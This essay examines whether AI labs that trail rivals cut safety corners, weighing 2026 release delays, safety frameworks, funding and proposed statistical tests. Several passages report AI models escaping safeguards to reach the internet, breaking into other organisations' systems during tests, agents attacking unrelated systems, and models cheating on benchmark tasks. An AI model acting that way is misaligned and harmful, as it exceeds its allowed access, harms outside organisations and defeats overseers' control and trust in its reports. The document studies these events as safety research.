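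Z.ai probably became more careful because its new model was more dangerous. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, although it trailed both at turning flaws into attacks. The precaution was also temporary, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights once they were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of cyberattacks.

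### Does a weaker model need less testing?

A follower could reasonably argue that it needs fewer tests because its models are less dangerous. Kimi K3's test results support part of this argument. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, it never became able to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The leading models managed it in 20 attempts on average.

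Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor such use or ban the attacker. UK AISI estimated that one long hacking attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A criminal might get more out of a cheap model without safeguards than out of a more capable one that refuses to help.

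Public weights also make the official comparisons harder to interpret. When CAISI tested safeguards on GLM-5.2, it ran the downloaded model on its own servers but tested American models with their companies' additional filters on. The comparison reflects what an attacker would realistically face, but part of the measured gap comes from the decision to publish weights rather than from careless training.

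### Mistral's thin record

Mistral, the French start-up, looks at first like a follower that has avoided scandal. It has published commitments on preventing child abuse, and in August 2026 it released Shieldstral, a small model that other developers can use to screen harmful text and images (SiliconANGLE, *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models*, 2026). An older version of its Mistral Large model, with a filter on its output, earned a "Very Good" rating in a French-language safety test (MLCommons, *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*).

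Without such a filter, the results can be much worse. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) found that two of Mistral's image-reading models were 60 times as likely as GPT-4o and a Claude model to produce material on child sexual exploitation. Enkrypt sells AI security products, so it profits from alarming results. But the Future of Life Institute also ranked Mistral last of nine companies. It found no tests for dangerous capabilities, no outside testing and no safety framework.

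Mistral doesn't seem to be racing for first place. It appeals to European customers who want independence from American suppliers, and it can succeed with them without having the best model. That makes it closer to a fast follower than a laggard. Its safety record is still as thin as DeepSeek's, so evidently a company can neglect safety documents without being desperate to catch up.

The table compares the four companies at one release each.

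| | Microsoft, Bing chatbot, February 2023 | xAI, Grok 4, July 2025 | Mistral, Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | DeepSeek, V4, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Microsoft's other businesses | Musk and outside investors | Outside investors and customers | Hedge fund |
| Tests for serious harm before release | Yes, according to Microsoft | Yes, according to an adviser | None disclosed | None disclosed |
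| Safety document at release | Account of its approach, but no system card | None; card 42 days later | Nothing on dangerous capabilities | Nothing on dangerous capabilities |
| Safety framework | Internal standard for responsible AI | Draft | None published | None published |
| Known failures | Hostile replies, already reported in trials | Hitler episode just before release; sexualised images later | Harmful answers from earlier image-reading models | Earlier models easy to misuse; exposed database of user chats |

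None of the four followers published a full system card on release day, regardless of who funded them. That fits the laggard hypothesis but is only weak evidence for it, because OpenAI and Google also failed to do so with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and pressure on every lab would produce the same pattern. It would also be wrong to treat Microsoft and xAI as typical followers, since both are well known for their failures in this area.

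 The comparison would mean more if it included followers chosen at random.

The four also differ in country, size and openness. In January 2025, security researchers at Wiz found an exposed DeepSeek database with more than a million records, including users' chats. DeepSeek secured it within about half an hour of Wiz's warning. Being small and growing suddenly could explain such a basic mistake as easily as racing could.

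The comparison is also harder because the companies made different promises. Mistral and Z.ai promised to publish safety frameworks when they signed the Seoul commitments, but the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that neither had done so. DeepSeek did equally little but broke no promise, because it hadn't signed. The institute's low grades also partly reflect unreturned surveys, since the three companies that failed overall, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, are not listed among those that returned one.

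Having a safety framework doesn't prove much either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published frameworks on four aspects of risk management, and the median score on each was between 16% and 21%.

### Anthropic in 2023

Anthropic is the strongest counterexample to the idea that followers cut corners. In 2023 it trailed OpenAI and depended on outside investors, so it should have been careless if either falling behind or relying on investors leads labs to cut corners.

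In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a major lab. In it, the company promised to pause training if its models became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. OpenAI followed with a framework that December and Google the next May. Anthropic had also let an outside group, which later became METR, test Claude for dangerous autonomous abilities before release.

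xAI makes a useful comparison, because it too began as a start-up that relied on outside money and trailed OpenAI. Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years, as had Anthropic's founders, several of whom left OpenAI partly over safety. The two companies' records are nevertheless near opposite ends of the Future of Life Institute's ranking, with Anthropic first and xAI seventh. Position, funding and stated concern about AI were all similar, so the difference must come from something else, such as whom the founders hired or what their customers wanted.

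However, Anthropic's promise to pause barely constrained it in 2023, because its models were far below the danger levels that would have triggered a pause. In February 2026, when its models were far more capable and it was competing for first place, Anthropic made any pause depend partly on what its competitors were doing. OpenAI, Google and Meta also weakened similar pledges. Anthropic made its strictest promise while it was behind and loosened it after catching up, the opposite of what the laggard hypothesis predicts.

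## Do labs hold back only when they are ahead?

Anthropic revised its 2023 promise to pause, and since February 2026 the promise has explicitly not applied when the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors. If other labs follow the same rule, written or not, we would expect only labs with a comfortable lead to slow down.

### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. The total danger depends on every developer, so if one careful lab stopped while others continued, the least careful labs would set the pace. The lab that stopped would also lose the ability to do safety research on the latest models. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says that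 Anthropic expects to fall behind if it slows down alone.

The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. One section concerns AI that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work by then and to publish a risk report that at least one outside expert has reviewed. It recommends that every developer also make a strong case that even a malicious insider with full access could not use the model to help cause a catastrophe, but it won't promise to meet that standard alone.

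Any lab could make the same argument. Most labs probably think their own safeguards are better than their rivals', so each can conclude that the world is safer if it keeps going. In the 2013 race model, a lab that fears a careless winner has high enmity, and a trailing lab with high enmity takes fewer precautions. A lab that sincerely worries about its rivals' safety standards could therefore lower its own.

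The 2023 promise was also weaker than it looked. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who pushed for the change writes that earlier versions already warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Anthropic had therefore left itself room to drop them while it was still behind, and its policy changed less as it caught up than the headline promises suggest.

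Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, even if the new policy did not require one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still included the appendix about competitors.

Other companies' frameworks have different conditions. Since April 2025 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has let the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and announce the adjustment publicly. Google's framework says the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the company would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that only matched what a rival had already released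 would not obviously meet that test.

Meta's and OpenAI's conditions most help labs that are behind, because the leader is the least likely to find that a rival has already released an equally dangerous system. The reasoning behind them is sensible if criminals can already download such a system without safeguards, but much weaker if the rival's model refuses dangerous requests, because a second model that complies would add a great deal of danger.

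Anthropic's condition doesn't distinguish a lab that leads by a week from one that trails by a year, since neither has a significant lead. It therefore fits both the thin-lead and laggard hypotheses, and can't show which better describes Anthropic. These clauses also show only what companies want to be free to do. We have to look at what they did in 2026, when several of them held something back, to find out whether they use that freedom.

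### What the front-runners delayed

The table lists the main steps that Anthropic and OpenAI took, apart from OpenAI's August delay of GPT-6 Astra.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Public release of Claude Mythos Preview, which went only to selected organisations | The model's hacking ability |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model had got round safeguards and reached the internet |
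| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Training of its next generation of models, for at least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Weak protection against misuse |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days | A trial speed limit on AI that improves AI |

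Some of these steps slow a lab down much more than others. A restricted release costs a lab sales, but its researchers can keep using the model to build the next one. The lab may pull further ahead while appearing to hold back. It can also look further behind than it is, because outsiders mostly compare publicly available models.

Anthropic's 14-day wait addresses this internal use. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the wait applies to any model that advances the frontier, and that Dario Amodei called it an experiment that might grow longer. Anthropic can still use its older models for research in the meantime, so how much it loses by waiting depends on how much better the new model is.

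Delaying training is a bigger sacrifice. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress. Constantin also reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. A lab that only wanted to look careful would probably not give up this much. But Anthropic alone decides when its progress is satisfactory, so outsiders have no standard for judging whether it restarted too soon.

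OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It released GPT-6.2 seven weeks later. A lab loses less by shelving a model when the next version is nearly ready, though OpenAI may have needed those weeks to fix what its researchers had found.

On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would set these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts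 text. It also decided to publish its progress on that measure, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

Publishing them would let rivals judge OpenAI's position more accurately, which could make the race more or less dangerous, depending on which race model is right. But the OpenAI essay is mostly a proposal, and the company's September pause is better evidence of what it will give up.

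### A lead of weeks

Neither company had a comfortable lead when it held back. OpenAI was either barely ahead or barely behind when it paused its training and shelved GPT-6.1. In September it led Anthropic by two points on the Epoch index, or a little under two months of progress, and soon afterwards it trailed by one point on Artificial Analysis' index.

Anthropic was still only narrowly ahead on that index in mid-November. Amodei wrote that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He had a reason to stress this, since a close race made his company's sacrifice look larger, but the independent scores also show a close race. Six weeks of progress adds about 1.6 points on the Epoch index, nearly as much as the gap between the two companies in September. Google was also moving quickly. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind attributed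 a leap in Gemini's performance to AI that improves AI.

These delays are evidence against the thin-lead hypothesis, which predicts that a lab this close to its rivals won't wait. They also go beyond what Anthropic's written policy requires. But six weeks is short enough that Anthropic might lose the lead and regain it with its next model. The delays don't show whether either lab would accept falling a year behind.

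Anthropic's commercial position may have been stronger than its technical one. In September, the media scholar Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to list its shares. A general slowdown would tend to keep the leader in front, which is a reason to be suspicious when the leader calls for one. But that doesn't explain why Anthropic then delayed its own training while its rivals could carry on, or why OpenAI paused as Anthropic was overtaking it.

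Companies that were further behind also held back in 2026. Meta delayed its agent Muse for five months, Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon for 13 days, and Z.ai kept the weights of GLM-5.3 private for two weeks. So a lab doesn't have to be ahead to hold back, though all three companies delayed releases rather than training.

That difference may partly reflect what gets reported. A leading lab can publicize its decision to postpone a training run. A lab that is behind will probably just look slow if it does the same, so it has good reason to keep the delay quiet.

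### More dangerous models

The models' growing capabilities explain the timing of these steps better than any lab's lead does. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet.

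He also said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world, deceive people or carry out serious cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026, he thought, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers had realistic examples of misbehaviour to work on. If he is right, a lab now gains more safety from each month of delay than it did in 2023, and might wait longer even if its lead were shorter.

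The argument is convenient for Anthropic, which was behind in 2023 and had the most to lose from a pause then. But the company's later behaviour is consistent with it. A few weeks before the November delay, Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. METR, which had examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

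The leading lab has the most capable model, which is usually also the most dangerous. If leaders turn out to delay their models more often than laggards do, the reason may be that their models need more work before release, not that a lead gives them time to spare. Z.ai is a useful exception because when it held back GLM-5.3, it was well behind the leaders overall but close to them in finding security flaws, the ability it was worried about.

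### Accidents during testing

In the summer of 2026, four companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests, according to KTVU. OpenAI reported on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. Anthropic said on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported one such case on 5 August, and Google reported three on 18 September.

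Of the four companies that reported such accidents, two were the front-runners, which had grown on outside investment, and two were trailing labs funded by advertising. The pattern would have favoured one of the hypotheses if only trailing labs, or only labs with outside investors, had reported accidents, but both groups did. We also don't know how many tests each company ran, how closely it watched them, how thoroughly it searched its records afterwards or how much it chose to publish.

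Disclosure varied by lab. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's announcement. Google disclosed its May accidents only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them four months later. xAI is not on KTVU's list, which could mean that it controls its models better, tests them less or says less about them.

Some of the accidents may also have had little to do with haste at the lab. Meta blamed its accident on a configuration error that gave the model internet access during a test run by Irregular, an outside security company. A lab that never tested whether its models could hack would have had no such accident to report, even if its models were more dangerous. The accidents are therefore a poor measure of corner-cutting.

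They are more useful for explaining why labs held back afterwards. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September delay followed an incident in which an internal model got round its safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 in response to behaviour it had seen for itself. Anthropic said no incident or credible fear of one had prompted its November delay. However, Amodei had written in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, so OpenAI's accident may have made Anthropic more careful too.

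Performance feedback theory can explain this. The freight railroads described earlier looked for safer methods when their accident rates were far from what they were used to. A lab that suddenly finds its models breaking into other companies' systems has missed a safety target rather than a capability target, and it can respond by slowing down whether it is ahead or behind.

### Shareholders and lawmakers

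Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading, which doesn't fit well with the idea that pressure from new shareholders makes labs hurry. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, though other news may also have moved the price. They closed at $106.45, still below the $111.50 at which they had started trading.

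The listing could have made the delay easier. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion, so it was in no danger of running out of money, and its co-founders hold a majority of the votes, so other shareholders could not overrule them. That would fit Amodei's claim that stronger finances help his company stick to its principles. But OpenAI paused in September while it was still unlisted and dependent on private investors.

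In September, before the listing, some observers suspected a commercial motive. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed to the tension between calling for a slowdown and preparing to sell shares. Anthropic had then committed unilaterally only to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which need not slow development. The November delay is a bigger sacrifice and is harder to dismiss as publicity. Even the first commitment has been hard to keep, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He writes that labs have let evaluators in but have not given them access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect intellectual property.

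Both companies also hoped for rules that would bind their competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei asked Congress for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators within the labs, and would limit self-improving AI and the overall pace of development. He presented Anthropic's own steps as showing that it believed in those principles. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

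A lab that wants such a law to relieve the pressure to race also has a reason to hold back for a few weeks before the law requires it, since lawmakers are more likely to believe a company that has already done what it wants required of everyone. On this account, the delays are partly an attempt to get the law passed, and might not continue if Congress did nothing.

Amodei gives another reason to set an example, which he calls a "race to the top". He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He concedes that this works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. A lab that believes this has reason both to be careful and to stay ahead, and these aims will sometimes conflict. thezvi objects that Anthropic's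 attempt to lead encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that by Amodei's account a lab could set a good example from second place.

The existing voluntary agreement does little to ease the pressure. In September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In his model, requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. A common limit on the share of computing power used to make models more capable lowers it to about 4%. The size of the difference depends on Gan's assumptions, but there is a difference because a lab that passes its audits still gains just as much from finishing first.

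## How could the claim be tested across many model releases?

Several labs held back models or training in 2026, but each had more than one possible reason, so a handful of well-known cases can't show which reason mattered most. A better test would compare hundreds of releases, including uneventful ones, to find out whether labs skipped more safety steps when they were behind.

A safety study could start from the releases listed in GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* and add what testing and documentation came with each model. The paper covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI's researchers found 68 that reached Europe late or never and, using public sources, tentatively attributed 56 of those to regulation. A safety study would have to ignore whether a model was late or missing in Europe. Meta delayed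 or withheld about 26% of its releases there, the highest rate of the four companies, and counting those cases would make its trouble with data protection law look like caution about safety.

Even a model's release date can be hard to determine. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, and opened it to the public on 9 July 2026, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Moonshot let people use Kimi K3 on its own servers eleven days before it published the weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four dates for each model: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and when a given kind of user can actually run it. The start of general public access is the best date for this study for most models, but the publication of the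 weights matters more for open models because the developer can't reverse it.

None of these dates covers use inside the lab. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use, and no other company in the institute's index disclosed how its external testing related to internal use. A study of releases would therefore miss a lab that took care before releasing a model to the public but not before letting its own staff use it.

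### How far behind, and on what date?

The study should measure a lab's gap to its best rival just before each release, because any later measurement would include the new model, which can change who is ahead.

In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's best model on 10 December 2025 was GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4. OpenAI was 2.9 points behind, or about 2.3 months at 15 points a year. The next day it released GPT-5.2, which scored 0.3 points more than Gemini 3 Pro. A researcher who measured positions after the release would record OpenAI as the leader and treat everything it did during its "code red" as the conduct of a leading lab.

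The day before release can also be the wrong date for measuring a lab's deficit, because the lab plans its testing earlier. The UK AI Security Institute tested three Anthropic models in a row, so these models can be compared without a change of lab or tester. The testing times come from miclchen's list, and the deficits come from Epoch AI's scores.

| Model | Time the institute had | Anthropic's deficit when testing began | Deficit the day before release |
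|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Under a week | 5.7 points | 5.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days | 3.6 points | 6.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 working days | 5.1 points | 5.1 points |

The release with the longest test had the largest deficit on the day before release, which counts against the laggard hypothesis, but the smallest deficit when testing began, which supports it. The results differ because Google released Gemini 3 Pro five days after the institute started testing Opus 4.5. Three releases are too few to settle the question, but they show that the choice of date can reverse the result.

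A researcher should therefore measure a lab's position in the race at the time of the decision being studied. For testing time, this is the lab's position when testing began, and for a missing system card, it is the position just before release. These positions will often differ because the lead changes so quickly.

Epoch's scores are also uncertain, and random errors in measured position make the effect of position look smaller than it is:

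estimated effect = true effect × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true gaps and E is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, the estimate will be about half the true effect. Because Epoch AI revises old scores, a researcher should use the ones a lab could have seen when it made the decision.

### Measuring corner-cutting

The delay of a system card is easy to measure, since both the card and the model usually have a date. But a six-page card and a 217-page report both count as zero days late if they come out on time. Researchers should count models that never get a card as still waiting for one, because leaving them out would remove the worst cases. Medical researchers do the same with patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

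The length of outside testing is a more direct measure of safety work, but few companies disclose it. miclchen's list has 13 entries, eight for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and one for Google. It has none for Meta, xAI or any Chinese lab. Because the list leaves out models whose developers disclosed no duration, a lab's absence could mean that it allowed no outside testing or that it didn't disclose how long the testing lasted.

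The number of days testers get is also a poor measure of what they could find out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as one of three parts of access, along with what testers can do with the model and what the developer tells them about it. Testers at the lowest level can only send the model questions and read its answers, while those at the highest can examine its internal workings and retrain it. Testers might therefore learn more in a week at the highest level than in a month at the lowest.

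Charnock and colleagues think the lowest level may be enough for a minor update, so a brief test doesn't always mean that a lab cut corners. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch, so the measure also has a narrow range.

The measure closest to the definition of corner-cutting is a count of the promised steps that a lab omitted. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic attempt at this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They turned eight promises that companies made in 2023 and 2024 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and looked for evidence in the public documents of 16 companies up to the end of 2024.

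Companies satisfied 53% of the questions on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, so rich conglomerates and labs that depended on outside investors both did comparatively well.

Wang and colleagues gave companies no credit for a promise without public evidence that they had kept it, even though most of the promises did not require them to publish anything. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their models' weights, but a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Wang and colleagues also gave each company one score rather than one per release, so the study can't show whether a company's conduct changed with its position in the race.

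Counting broken promises under the July 2023 wording would also make laggards look better than they were, because that version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company that never caught up could release model after model without the promises applying to any of them. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

In 2024, sixteen companies made further promises at the Seoul summit. The following February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their promises, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Some promises are very easy to keep. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes one company that promised a model card with every new deployment, but the card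 would include only its results on public benchmarks. To avoid rewarding vague promises, a study could also check every release against the same list of safety steps.

Ratings such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index cover much more. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven experts graded nine companies. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The experts also knew which company they were grading, so its reputation could have influenced them. The index comes out only twice a year, so several releases share each grade.

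Some changes in rank between editions fit the laggard hypothesis, but other factors may partly explain them. From winter 2025 to summer 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth as it caught up with the leaders, and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh as it fell behind. Over the same period, the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and the incidents indicator counted against xAI because of Grok's sexualised images. xAI also failed to return the institute's survey, which counts towards the grade, for the first time since the first edition. The index's risk assessment section would suit this study better than the overall grade, because it leaves out matters like military contracts and whistleblowing policy.

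### A regression, and why funding drops out

With this information for each release, a researcher could estimate

omissions = β · behind + λ · ahead + γ · danger + lab + period + error

"Omissions" is the number of promised safety steps the lab skipped. "Behind" is the number of points by which it trailed its best rival, or zero if it led. "Ahead" is the number of points by which it led, or zero if it trailed. The laggard hypothesis predicts a positive β (more omissions with a bigger deficit), and the thin-lead hypothesis predicts a negative λ (fewer omissions with a bigger lead). The researcher should also compare small, medium and large deficits, because airlines had the most accidents near their profit targets and weightlifters took the most risk just behind the leaders.

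"Danger" is how much harm the model could do, for example by helping with cyberattacks. The same outside testers should measure it for every model after release. If the measure relied on each lab's own tests, a lab that hardly looked for danger would seem to have a safe model.

The "lab" term is each lab's average, which accounts for lasting differences such as careful founders or bad habits. The "period" term is the average across labs in each quarter, which accounts for new laws and other events that affect every lab. With both terms included, β compares a lab with its own usual conduct, after allowing for changes across the industry.

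The period term would also absorb competitive pressure that affected every lab equally. To test whether that shared pressure led to omissions, the researcher would have to check whether average omissions across all labs were higher in periods when more labs were close to the front.

The lab term has a similar effect on funding. If the researcher codes funding as 1 for a division of a conglomerate and 0 for an independent lab, Google is 1 at every release, so its difference from its own average is always 0. A variable that never changes within a lab can't explain why the lab's conduct changed. The regression could still show whether conglomerate divisions and independent labs react differently to falling behind, because their positions in the race do change.

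Dropping the lab term would allow the model to include funding, but the estimated effect would depend on a comparison between a few companies. Google's fortieth release adds almost nothing to that comparison, because Google's source of funding is the same for every release. GovAI's 375 releases come from only two conglomerates and two labs that grew on outside investment. Even if both conglomerates were worse than both of the other labs, a split at least that extreme in either direction would occur by chance in two of the six possible ways to choose two labs from four (p = 0.33).

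Testing the effect of position takes fewer labs but many releases. Suppose that each extra point a model is behind shortens its outside testing by one day, that deficits within a lab have a standard deviation of 3 points, and that other factors make testing times vary with a standard deviation of 7 days. A researcher would then need about 43 releases for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level, and miclchen's list has 13. If errors in the scores halved the apparent effect, the researcher would need about 90.

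### What eight labs can show

Suppose a researcher ranks eight labs by safety, four of them independent and four with rich parent companies. The independent labs can occupy 70 different sets of ranks. By chance, they would take the top four or the bottom four in 2 cases out of 70, so perfect separation has an exact two-sided p-value of 0.029. If the labs in fourth and fifth place then swap ranks, 4 arrangements are at least as extreme, so p rises to 0.057 and the result is no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

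The Future of Life Institute's summer scores, which run from 0 to 4.3, provide a real example. We leave out xAI because its owner had just changed. "Front" marks the four labs with the best models on Epoch's index at the start of June 2026.

| Lab | Safety score | Main source of money | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Outside investors and customers | Front |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Outside investors and customers | Front |
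| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Parent company | Front |
| Meta | 1.32 | Parent company | Front |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Outside investors and customers | Behind |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Parent company | Behind |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Hedge fund | Behind |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Outside investors and customers | Behind |

Position in the race separates the labs perfectly (p = 0.029). Funding barely separates them, since labs with outside investors rank first, second, fifth and last (p = 48/70, or 0.69). The laggard hypothesis predicts this pattern.

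This is still weak evidence. Meta's best model was only 1.4 points ahead of Alibaba's, and if the two labs swapped positions, p would rise to 0.11. All four labs at the front are American and none of the others are, so the comparison could equally be measuring nationality. For instance, American companies were under more pressure to publish in English, which graders who rely on public documents would reward. The scores also come from a single date, so they can't show whether any lab became less careful when it fell behind.

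### What could mislead the study

Cutting corners may itself move a lab ahead. If rivals' scores rise 15 points a year, a lab that releases six weeks earlier by skipping tests faces rivals about 1.7 points weaker than if it had waited. Corner-cutting would then be associated with a better position, which could hide a real tendency of laggards to cut corners. The same problem affected the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players moved ahead by choosing Unsafe. The lab term removes the effect of a lab's permanent habits, but not the effect of a temporary lapse that moved the lab up.

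Leaders also face stricter rules because their models can do more harm. In June 2026, within days of Claude Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it on national security grounds. A researcher who looked only at dates might mistake the government's order for Anthropic's own caution. Adjusting for how dangerous each model is helps, but officials may still pay more attention to a dangerous model from a famous lab than to an equally dangerous one from a lesser-known follower.

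Most of the measures described so far concern what labs disclose, and a lab can disclose a lot about an unsafe model. Independent tests of the models avoid that problem. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, published results on 17 benchmarks in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on 0.8% of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 on 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 62.8%. But Google's Gemini 4 models did best at resisting instructions hidden in web pages and other content, so a lab's rank depends on the test and on which of its models the testers choose. The results also measure how safe a model is, which depends partly on how hard it was to make safe. A lab that skipped no safety work could therefore still produce a less safe model than a luckier rival that skipped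 a lot.

Relying on famous failures would also bias the test. People remember Bard, Llama 4 and Grok 4 because something went wrong, and all three came from labs that had been trailing. The researcher should therefore list every release above a set level of capability before looking at how any lab behaved, and include labs that later dropped out of the race, such as Inflection.

A researcher with this many measures could also find an effect by luck. Four outcomes and two dates for measuring position give eight tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 34%. Choosing the main outcome and date in advance would prevent this.

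### Surprises, mergers and legal records

A researcher could compare a lab's safety steps in the months before and after a rival's surprise release. Such a release changes the lab's position overnight, whatever the lab has been doing, so this test largely avoids the problem of careless labs moving ahead. However, every other lab falls behind the new leader at the same time, so there is no unaffected lab to compare against. Comparing big surprises with small ones would be better. For example, Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous best model by 2.9 points, and GPT-5.2 Pro then beat Gemini 3 Pro by 1.3. If falling behind causes corner-cutting, labs should cut more corners after the bigger jumps.

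Unexpected releases that narrow a leader's advantage without overtaking the leader would similarly test the thin-lead hypothesis. But good examples are scarce, because one OpenAI model often replaced another at the top of the index and labs often anticipate their rivals' launches. January 2025 is a better date to study, because few people outside China expected DeepSeek's R1 to match the best public models.

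A researcher could test the funding hypothesis within a single lab by comparing its releases before and after a change of ownership. xAI is an obvious candidate because SpaceX absorbed it in early 2026, but its position in the race changed at about the same time. Grok 4 had the same Epoch score as OpenAI's o3 when it came out in July 2025, while Grok 4.3 was nine points behind the leader the following April. If xAI became less careful, either its new owner or its worse position could explain it. The two changes are also linked, because a lab that is falling behind has more reason to join a richer company. Anthropic's stock-market listing is a cleaner test, since the company was near the front both before and after, but a researcher would need several more of its releases to see any effect.

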